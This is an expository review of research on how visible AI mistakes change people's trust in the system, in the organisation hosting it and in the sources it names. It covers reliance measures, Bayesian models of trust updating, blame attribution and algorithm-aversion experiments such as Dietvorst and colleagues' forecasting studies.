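# How Visible AI Mistakes Change Trust in the System, the Organisation Behind It and the Sources It Names

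## Trust, reliance and the difference between calibrated and blanket distrust

AI systems make mistakes when they answer questions, make forecasts and summarise documents, and users sometimes find out. Research on how people respond began with studies of automatic controllers in factories and cockpits, and now deals mostly with chatbots and other decision aids. Besides trust in the system, it covers trust in the company or public body that often delivers an AI answer, and in the newspaper, expert or institution the answer may name as its authority. A mistake can reduce trust in any of them, whether or not they had a part in it.

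In an invented example, a customer asks the chatbot on her bank's website how much of her savings the deposit guarantee would cover if the bank failed. The chatbot answers €150,000 and credits the figure to the Evening Gazette. The limit in the European Union is €100,000, and that is the only figure the Evening Gazette has printed. The chatbot is the *system*, the AI that produces the answer. The bank is the *host*, meaning the company, platform or public body through which people reach the system. The newspaper is the *source*, meaning the publisher, person or institution that the system names as the origin of its information. *Misattribution* is crediting a source with something it did not say. *Spillover* is a change in trust in something other than the system that made the mistake, as when the customer thinks less of the bank or the newspaper.

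### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief or feeling that a system, host or source will be right or act well. Reliance is what the person does, such as following an answer or paying for it. The customer trusts the chatbot if she expects its figure to be correct, and relies on it if she uses that figure to decide to put €140,000 into one account.

In *Trust in automation*, a review from which later researchers still take their definitions, Lee and See (2004) explained why trust and reliance can differ. They used a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it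 on takes too long. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

People can also rely on an AI they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students thought teaching assistants were more reliable than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them. One called it "terrible at math" but still used it when stuck at two in the morning. Eight interviews can show that this happens, but not how common it is.

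Trust predicts behaviour fairly well where convenience and embarrassment matter less. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had laypeople and doctors each work through 30 problems with a simulated AI. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, decided whether to accept it, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Only 20 doctors took part in each condition, and the figures pool answers from different people, so they do not distinguish doctors whose trust had just dropped from those who never had much.

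### How a mistake becomes visible

A wrong answer affects trust only after someone learns that it is wrong. The customer might notice the error herself, because she remembers the real limit or looks for the newspaper article and can't find it. Someone else, such as a bank clerk, might tell her. In experiments, the researcher often shows the correct answer after each question, which is called *ground-truth feedback*. Or she might find out when the bank fails and €40,000 of her savings turns out not to be covered.

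How a person learns of a chatbot's mistakes probably matters. Someone who catches an error unaided knows something about the subject, and so may have some idea which other answers to doubt, whereas someone who hears only that the chatbot "makes mistakes" has no such guide.

Mistakes can also be hard to notice, because a wrong answer can be as fluent and confident as a right one. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to chatbots like the bank's, which people use to complete a task rather than to test the system. They separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. A user can have doubts and not check, or check and miss the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. So when people in an experiment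 keep accepting wrong answers, it is often unclear whether they noticed the mistakes.

### One hundred answers

*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the actual chance that the answer is right. With *blanket distrust*, people accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user accepts 72 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. The user has made 76 good decisions, by accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 4 wrong ones. The user then learns of some of the mistakes and responds in one of two ways.

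| | Before | After blanket distrust | After better calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 76 | 64 | 86 |
| Overreliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Underreliance (share of right answers rejected) | 10% | 30% | 10% |

Overreliance falls in both cases, so a study that counted only accepted wrong answers would report an improvement either way. Yet the user with blanket distrust avoids 4 wrong answers at the price of 16 right ones, and ends up well below the 80 good decisions that come from accepting everything. (The count is generous in one respect. It treats the rejection of a wrong answer as good even if the user then fails to find the right one.)

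Some tests for excessive reliance do not distinguish calibrated from blanket distrust. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three tests, one of which counts reliance as excessive if people accept answers more often than the system is right. At the start the user accepts 88 answers from a system that is right 80 times, and fails. After blanket distrust the user accepts 68 and passes, but makes 12 fewer good decisions. Under another test, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, and the user passes that one throughout. The total number of acceptances alone is weak evidence of how well people decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an extreme case. If an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their accuracy can be anything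 from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they override.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put the distinction into mathematics. They were trying to resolve a contradiction. Teams of people and AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on it too little. Yet when researchers count the errors, most come from accepting the AI's wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree:

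γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

They then compare three expected scores. R is the score of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information as the real person, and B is the real person's score. Rᵐ, which lies between them, is the score of a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does but can choose when. R − Rᵐ is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. Rᵐ − B is the "discrimination loss", which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining person and AI could add over the better of the two alone, so that results from different experiments are on the same scale.

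A rough version of this analysis works for the 100 answers, with an all-knowing judge as the ideal (a stricter standard than theirs). If that judge had to accept 88 answers, as the user does at the start, it would accept all 80 right ones and 8 wrong ones, making 92 good decisions. So of the 24 good decisions the user misses at the start, 8 are lost by accepting too many answers and 16 by sorting right answers from wrong ones poorly. After blanket distrust the user misses 36, 12 by accepting too few answers and 24 by poor sorting. After better calibration, 2 are lost by accepting the wrong number of answers and 12 by poor sorting. Poor sorting causes the larger loss in all three cases, and becoming more or less willing to accept answers in general does not fix it.

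In the quiz games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams both underrelied and overrelied on AI. They missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct AI advice, and took wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the share of missed chances rose to 64.5%. Measures that reduce overreliance can also increase underreliance. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) gives the example of cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people stop and think before they accept advice.

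### How researchers measure the change

A researcher who wants to know what a mistake did to trust has to choose something to measure, and the choice affects the answer.

The simplest approach is to ask people to choose between advisers. In one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants decided whether a statistical model's estimate or a person's would determine their bonus. Much of the evidence for algorithm aversion, the preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better, comes from choices like this. These choices have real stakes but don't measure the strength of a preference, since someone who barely prefers the human makes the same choice as someone who would never use the algorithm.

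*Weight of advice* is finer. The person makes a numerical estimate, sees the adviser's, and makes a final one:

weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards an adviser's, from zero if they ignore the advice to one if they adopt it outright. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked students for the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. If a student guesses 1905, the adviser says 1830, and the student settles on 1885, the weight is 20/75, or about 0.27, which was also the mean across Yaniv's 30 students. An even split would have given 1867 or 1868, closer to the correct date of 1869. Logg and colleagues used the same measure to compare advisers. They gave 202 people identical advice about the weight of a person in a photograph. The average weight of advice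 was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people.

Weight of advice requires numerical answers and cannot be calculated when the advice matches a person's first guess. More importantly, a lower weight after a mistake could mean either calibrated or blanket distrust. Researchers can tell the two apart only by comparing the weight people give to good advice with the weight they give to bad advice.

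*Bets and bids* penalise people for being wrong. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, built a trivia game in which players see only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", and either rely on it or say they will look the answer up. Relying on a right answer wins points, relying on a wrong one loses them, and looking it up scores nothing. If the gain and the loss are equal, relying wins points on average whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so the choice shows roughly how likely the player thinks the answer is to be right. The players knew that their points did not affect their pay, so they had little at stake.

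*Rating scales* measure the trust people report. They range from a single question, like Srinivasan and Thomason's, to the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, which also has a three-item short form. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), scores on both versions change when researchers vary how trustworthy a system is, and the short form predicts whether people intend to rely on it. Intending to rely on a system is still different from relying on it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) pairs a trust rating with a task in which people flag errors, on the grounds that stated trust does not reliably predict how carefully they check.

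Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, similarly conclude from 22 experiments that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI at the right moments. Even accepting a right answer is weak evidence of this if the person would have given it anyway. In 20 of the experiments, people therefore decided once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. This lets researchers count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI's is wrong. Most participants were laypeople or paid online workers with little at stake in the tasks, so the rates may not apply to professionals.

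### From control rooms to chatbots

Engineers and psychologists developed most of these ideas for machines that did not talk. Thomas Sheridan argued in the 1970s and 1980s that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with each other. Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee tested the idea in laboratory experiments. For his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee had operators run a simulated pasteurisation plant. He compared their use of the automatic controllers with how much they said they trusted the controllers and how confident they said they were in controlling the plant manually.

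In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of automation that would have helped *disuse*. Lee and See give examples of the harm each can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

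Lee and See proposed aiming for appropriate trust, when the goal had often seemed to be greater trust. They use three properties to describe how well trust matches a machine's abilities. Calibration, in their narrow sense, means that the level of trust fits the level of ability. Resolution means that differences in ability produce matching differences in trust. Specificity means that trust applies to particular functions and moments. Someone who gives each of the system's 100 answers an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated in this sense but has no idea which 20 to reject. The bank's customer would do better to trust the chatbot on opening hours and doubt it on legal limits.

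Lee and See also distinguish between trust based on performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). People draw inferences from one to another, so a single error can affect trust in more than the answer that contained it. The wrong figure for the deposit guarantee is a failure of performance, but the false credit to the Evening Gazette might also make the customer wonder how the chatbot finds its answers, and whether the bank introduced it to help her or to save on staff. She doesn't have to extend her doubts to the bank, though. Lee and See cite workplace research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on its support and fairness. If trust in chatbots and banks is at all similar, the customer could stop trusting the chatbot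 and keep her opinion of the bank, at least until she sees how it handles her complaint.

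## Theory: how far one mistake should move trust, and who should lose it

Suppose the bank's customer learns that the chatbot was wrong about the deposit guarantee. How much less she should trust its next answer depends on how much she already knew about the chatbot. Whether she should also lose trust in the bank or the Evening Gazette depends on how likely each is to have been at fault. Probability theory gives a standard for both judgements, and psychologists have several explanations of why people might not meet it.

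### How far trust should fall

A common model of trust uses the Beta distribution, which describes a belief about an unknown success rate with two numbers, α and β. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) interprets them as the numbers of successes and failures a person expects before seeing any evidence. Each right answer then adds one to α, and each wrong answer adds one to β. Expected accuracy is α/(α + β).

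If the customer's belief amounts to a record of 9 right answers and 1 wrong one, she expects the chatbot to be right 90% of the time. One more error lowers that to 9/11, or 82%. If her belief amounts to 90 right and 10 wrong, she also starts at 90%, but the error lowers it only to 90/101, or 89%. The same error can therefore justify a large drop in trust or almost none. A steep fall among people who are new to a system is not in itself a sign of bias, and a trust rating alone can't show whether the fall is justified, because it doesn't show how much experience the rating is based on.

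When trust is high, an error should also move it more than a success does. With the shorter record, a right answer would have raised expected accuracy from 0.90 to only 0.91. The fall after an error is nine times the rise after a success, although both count equally in the record, and the customer would need nine right answers in a row to get back to 0.90. In general, the ratio of fall to rise is α/β, so successes move trust more when expected accuracy is below 50%.

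All this assumes that the customer knows the answer was wrong. Often she has only her own opinion to judge it by. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) sets out a model by Eric Olsson for such cases, in which a person revises belief in a claim and trust in whoever made it at the same time. If P is the probability she gave the claim beforehand and t is the accuracy she expects of the speaker, her new belief in the claim is

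tP / (tP + (1 − t)(1 − P))

Suppose the chatbot tells her that the guarantee covers all of her €140,000. She vaguely remembers a lower limit and had given this a 10% chance. With t at 0.90, the formula raises that to 50%. With the shorter record, her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy falls to 0.86, about half as far as it would after a proven error. If she had thought the claim 90% likely, the same wrong answer would have slightly raised her estimate, so errors that seem plausible increase trust until someone corrects them.

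### Who should lose it

When an AI assistant summarises a news article and the summary turns out to be wrong, the fault may lie with the assistant or with the article. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. An outlet's articles are wrong 2% of the time. The assistant distorts 20% of what it summarises. The two faults occur independently, and either one makes the summary wrong. A summary is then right with probability 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784 and wrong with probability 0.216, so

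P(outlet erred | summary wrong) = 0.02 / 0.216 ≈ 9%

A reader might instead believe that the assistant distorts only 1% of what it summarises. For this reader, a wrong summary has probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0298, and the chance that the outlet erred becomes 0.02/0.0298, or 67%. Misplaced trust in the AI therefore shifts blame to the outlet, even though the outlet is as accurate as before.

Combining the two calculations shows how much trust the outlet should lose. Suppose the reader's opinion of the outlet is equivalent to a record of 2 wrong articles in 100.

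| Share of summaries the reader thinks the assistant distorts | Chance that the outlet erred | Reader's new estimate of the outlet's error rate (before: 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 2.07% |
| 5% | 29% | 2.27% |
| 1% | 67% | 2.64% |

One wrong summary does the outlet little harm in any row, but the increase in the last row is nine times that in the first, and it would add up over many summaries. A reader who wrongly trusts the assistant this much is also slow to find out, because they see only a 34% chance that it distorted the summary and so learn little about it from an error that was probably its own. Opening the original article would show them where the error came from, if they can tell whether the article is right.

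The bank customer's case is more extreme because the Evening Gazette never printed the figure. If it has not occurred to her that the chatbot might have misattributed it, she will be certain that the newspaper is to blame.

### Why people may judge differently

One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments with nearly 275 students on a visual detection task. The students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, yet they were more likely to neglect the automated aids during the task. To explain the mismatch, the researchers proposed a "perfect automation" schema, a belief that machines don't make errors. They inferred this belief from the students' behaviour. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* later tried to measure it with a questionnaire, dividing it into high expectations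 and all-or-none thinking.

All-or-none thinking can make a steep fall in trust look logical. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that a system never errs and a 20% chance that it is right only 70% of the time. The user's expected accuracy is then 94%. A single error rules out perfection and lowers expected accuracy to 70%, and a second error changes nothing. The schema predicts that the first mistake causes most of the loss of trust, especially among people who expected the most.

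People expect a lot of algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had a statistical model rank American states by their number of airline passengers. Participants who had seen no forecasts thought the model would place 61% of the states exactly right, but it placed only 12% correctly. Participants in every group thought the model more likely than the human to be exactly right, including groups that mostly bet on the human. These results count against the idea, which Dietvorst and colleagues trace to Robyn Dawes, Hillel Einhorn and Scott Highhouse, that people choose human forecasters in the hope of a perfect forecast.

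Recent work also casts doubt on the idea that failures reduce trust in machines more than trust in people. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, reports that trust falls after a failure and recovers in the same way for human and AI advisers, but is lower for AI throughout. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical records of successes and failures, attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or dice. The number of past successes affected expectations most when people thought the forecaster was human, less for AI, and least for dice.

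A broader idea is that mistakes reduce trust when they are surprising, whether or not anyone expected perfection. Judee Burgoon developed expectancy violations theory in the 1970s to explain how people react when others stand unexpectedly close or far away, and the same reasoning applies to errors. People base their expectations of AI partly on what they know about humans, for whom failing an easy task suggests low ability. Suppose a maths student is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that strong students get an easy sum wrong 1% of the time and weak students 20% of the time. One such error raises the chance that the student is weak from 50% to 95%. An error on a hard problem, which strong students get wrong 50% of the time and weak students 90% of the time, raises it only to 64%.

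Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply this reasoning to AI, where it can mislead them. In their first test, an early version of ChatGPT got 82% of 414 school maths problems right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success did not correlate with how hard people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, and lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy one. In a second test, parents and expectant parents saw real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where to install the seat or recommend baby food; both answers are unhelpful, but the second is stranger. Across pairs of answers that parents had rated equally useless, the stranger ones lowered people's estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more.

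The effect may not carry over to decisions about using a system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage use more than errors on hard ones. Their 577 participants bid an average of $0.23 to use the tool after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can tolerate strange errors if the pattern is clear enough to learn.

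Beliefs about learning may matter too. Dawes suggested in 1979 that people resist algorithms because algorithms cannot learn, and Highhouse suggested in 2008 that people assume human forecasters improve with experience. Participants in four of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies did rate humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. If such beliefs matter, people should lose less trust in a machine after an error when they think it can learn. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, cite a 2021 study by Berger and colleagues that found this. Forgiving an adviser who learns is reasonable, because old errors are weaker evidence about someone who has improved. The Beta calculation ignores this because it assumes constant accuracy. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot whose developer has replaced the underlying model, although its old successes are then weaker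 evidence too.

Bad news may also count for more than good news. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that social and technological changes systematically destroy trust in those who manage risks such as nuclear power. He attributed the stronger effect of negative events to an "asymmetry principle", which holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same imbalance when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But under the Beta calculation, bad news should move trust more than good news whenever trust is high. A study therefore shows bias only if it finds that errors weigh more than people's prior beliefs justify.

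Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a way to check. They gave successes and failures separate weights, wˢ and wᶠ, in the Beta calculation, and fitted these to the trust ratings of 39 people who worked with simulated drones for 100 trials. For most people failures had the larger weight. If a system is right with probability r, trust in this model eventually settles at

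r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ)

In Guo and Yang's example, where successes have a weight of 20 and failures a weight of 50, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.78, and more experience does not bring it closer to 0.9. But a trust rating is not quite an estimate of accuracy, so the extra weight on failures may partly reflect how people use the scale. The model also fits some people badly, including four participants who reported almost no trust from beginning to end.

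Attribution theory deals with who loses trust after a mistake, whereas these accounts concern how much trust is lost. Fritz Heider founded the theory in the 1950s with his work on how ordinary people explain events, and Harold Kelley and Bernard Weiner developed it. In Weiner's version, people ask who or what caused a failure, whether someone could have prevented it, and whether the cause will last. Kelley added that people give less weight to one possible cause when they know of another. This matches the blame calculation, in which people blame the outlet less when they know the assistant is unreliable.

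The bank chose the chatbot and could have tested it on legal limits, though it did not write the answer. Attribution theory predicts that a host loses more trust when people think it could have prevented the mistake, and less when it shows that the mistake will not recur. People may also react less negatively to the bank because an algorithm made the mistake. Longoni and colleagues cite research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, who found that people reacted less negatively to a brand's harmful error when an algorithm had caused it than when a person had, because they held the algorithm less responsible.

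Finally, people may extend a mistake to systems that had no part in it. Research that grew out of Henri Tajfel's work on social categories in the 1960s found that people tend to see the members of groups they don't belong to as much alike. Quattrone and Jones in 1980 and Nisbett and colleagues in 1983 found that people generalise more readily from one member to the rest when a group seems uniform. Longoni and colleagues argue that if all algorithms seem alike, one algorithm's failure should lower expectations of another more than one employee's failure lowers expectations of a colleague. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much the systems have in common. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies build their own systems or buy them from different contractors, so those systems probably share little. But two banks' chatbots might well run on the same model, in which case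 a fault in one is some evidence about the other.

One mistake can also lead people to distrust everything else the same system does. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. A customer who thinks this way will doubt what the chatbot says about opening hours because it was wrong about the deposit guarantee.

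### Predictions to test

- If people learn from a system's record roughly as the Beta calculation recommends, an error after a long run of right answers lowers trust less than the same error at the start.
- If they expect perfection, the first error does most of the damage and later ones add little.
- If bad news has extra weight, an error moves trust more than a success does even among people who think the system is usually wrong.
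- Human advisers recover from mistakes faster than AI advisers, unless people believe that the AI learns.
- A news outlet named in a wrong summary loses more trust among readers who think AI rarely distorts the news, and less among those who check the original article.
- A host loses more trust for a mistake it could have caught than for one it could not have foreseen.
- An AI system's failure lowers trust in unrelated AI systems more than a person's failure lowers trust in other people.

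## Experiments that let people choose between an algorithm and a human

In many experiments on visible mistakes, participants choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's will determine their pay. Before choosing, they may see how well the model forecasts, how well the person does, both, or neither. In the studies that gave algorithm aversion its name, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was the better forecaster. Other studies have found that people prefer algorithms, partly because the participants in those studies had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

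### Five studies of one choice

Dietvorst and colleagues used two tasks. In one, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience. In the other, they ranked American states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and number of major airports. The model had the same information as the participants and made smaller errors in every study.

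| Study | Task | People | Choice | Bonus | Average error of model and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students | 361 | Model or self | $1 for each of 10 forecasts within 5 percentiles | 22.1 and 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | Students | 206 | Model or self | Three different rules | 22.6 and 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410 | Model or self | $1 for one perfect forecast, less $0.15 per rank of error | 4.5 and 8.9 ranks |
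| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036 | Model or self | As in 3a | 4.3 and 8.3 ranks |
| 4 | Students | 354 | Model or another person | As in 1 | 22.0 and 26.6 percentiles |

In every study but the second, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made practice forecasts and learned the correct answer after each, one saw the model's forecasts with the correct answers, one saw both sets of results, and one went straight to the bet. In Study 4, participants who would have made practice forecasts instead saw those of someone from Study 1. In Study 2, everyone saw both sets of results, and only the payment rule varied.

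People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it in all four studies that compared the groups. *Reproducing the original findings*, a course page that reanalyses the data from Study 3b, gives the number in each group who bet on the model:

| | Had not seen the model's results | Had seen the model's results |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen their own results | 54% (145 of 267) | 44% (111 of 253) |
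| Had seen their own results | 60% (157 of 261) | 42% (106 of 255) |

The bottom row best isolates the effect of seeing the model's errors. Everyone in it had practised the task and seen correct answers, so they all had some idea how hard it was. The two groups differed only in whether they had also seen the model's forecasts, and those who had were much less likely to bet on it (42% against 60%). The top row is a less clean comparison because people who went straight to the bet had seen no correct answers. People who had seen their own errors bet on the model about as often as those who had not (51% against 49%).

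The experiment shows the effect of seeing a model's results, not of seeing errors in particular, since no group watched a model that made no errors. Dietvorst and colleagues assume that people would readily choose a model that made none.

Losing confidence in the model could also be reasonable, if people had expected too much of it. They had in one respect. In Study 3b, people who had not seen the model perform greatly overestimated how many states it would place exactly right. Those who had watched it thought about 31%, which was still too high but closer to the truth. But the bonus depended on how close a forecast came, and on that question people who had seen the evidence were further from the truth:

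| Average error, in ranks | Model | Human | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen neither | 5.1 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Estimate by people who had seen both | 6.5 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Actual error in the practice forecasts | 4.4 | 8.3 | 3.9 |

People who had seen both sets of results were, on average, almost exactly right about their own errors but overestimated the model's errors by about 50%. After the practice forecasts, they should have concluded that the model's advantage was larger than people assumed, but they concluded that it was smaller. These estimates are stronger evidence of bias than the bets, although they varied widely from person to person.

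Beliefs about accuracy do not fully explain the bets either. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model make smaller errors than the human. Even these people were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform, though in Study 3a that difference could be due to chance. Among people who said they were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human.

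Some of the reluctance to choose the model seems to come from people's attachment to their own judgement. Participants were more willing to bet on the model over another person (Study 4) than over themselves (Study 1). In Study 2, fewer people chose the model when forecasts within 20 percentiles earned the bonus than when the rules were stricter. The easier target raised their confidence in their own forecasts without changing their confidence in the model.

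### Letting people adjust the forecast

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would choose an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts a little. Participants predicted high school students' percentile scores on a maths test, and learned beforehand that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In a laboratory study with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

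The size of the permitted change made little difference to how many people chose the model. In an online study with 816 people, 47% chose it when they could not alter its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5, and 68% by up to 2. A change of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a model that misses by 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some say in the forecast whether or not it let them fix the errors.

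Participants in both studies had only heard about the model's errors. In the final study, 818 people also received feedback. They made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how far off these had been, and chose a method for ten more. In an earlier manuscript of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues report that only people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident after the feedback, although their forecasts were, if anything, slightly better than the others'. In the second round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust them.

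Control therefore seems to have made people judge the model less harshly for its errors. Another possible explanation is that people who had adjusted the forecasts blamed themselves for some of the error, since they were partly responsible for the results.

Limited adjustments made little difference to accuracy, but unlimited adjustments reduced it. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 for people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles, 18.2 for those who left it alone, 20.3 for those who could adjust it without limit, and 24.5 for those who ignored it. Participants had picked these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in skill or care. But unlimited adjustment also did worse than the unchanged model in the first round, when the researchers had assigned the methods at random.

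In a version with airline passengers, which appears in the earlier manuscript, 77% of people chose the model when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount, compared with 47% when they could change nothing. Yet their forecasts were no more accurate, partly because they made large changes. About as many people chose the model when they could make only small adjustments to all the forecasts, and those adjustments reduced accuracy less.

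### Why other experiments find that people prefer algorithms

Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, in participants who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The people in Study 3b who went straight to the bet had not seen the model make mistakes either, and 54% of them chose it. The two sets of results are compatible if people view algorithms favourably at first and lose confidence when they see errors.

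*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants received forecasting advice, some of it bad, from a human or a computer. Overall, participants did not use the human's advice more than the computer's, but after bad advice, use of the computer's advice fell significantly more than use of the human's.

Researchers could find aversion or appreciation in the same population depending on how they measure preference. A bet forces people to choose one forecaster, whereas weight-of-advice tasks let them combine two opinions. In the laboratory study on adjustable forecasts, one group saw the model's forecasts and could use them freely. Their final answers were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who didn't see its forecasts. The model evidently influenced them a lot, yet only 32% of a comparable group had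 been willing to rely on its forecasts entirely.

The usual test asks participants to give up their own forecast for an algorithm's. *Not So Averse After All* raises a similar objection to this test and uses a different measure. Logg and colleagues found that participants' preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another person's, which fits the difference between Studies 1 and 4.

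These differences in design do not explain every result, because seeing errors is neither necessary nor sufficient for aversion to algorithms. Logg and colleagues describe research by Dijkstra and others in which people solving logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" than from a human, even after seeing the system make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron in which people imagined being patients deciding whether to have an operation. These participants followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's, although they had seen no errors.

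### Replications and meta-analyses

Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b as a replication because some similar studies before 3a had given weaker results, and they wanted to rule out chance. *Replication report resources*, from the same course as the reanalysis, puts the effect at about 14 percentage points, comparing everyone who saw the model's results with everyone who did not, and describes this as smaller than the effect in Study 1. It lists only one published replication by other researchers, a 2021 study in which Jung and Seiter found an effect of similar size. The result for airline passengers therefore looks solid, but one outside replication is not much for such an influential finding.

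Recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, mostly measure whether people prefer humans to AI in general. They express the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative value here means that people preferred the human.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average difference (d = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging a human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person judging an AI about 56% of the time. They also argue that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly, and often results from how researchers study it.

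Xin Qin and colleagues reached a similar view of context in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). They proposed that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and see no need for it to consider them as individuals. If either condition is missing, they prefer a human. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that the analysis covered 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants. The following averages come from a check that left out eight outliers:

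| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

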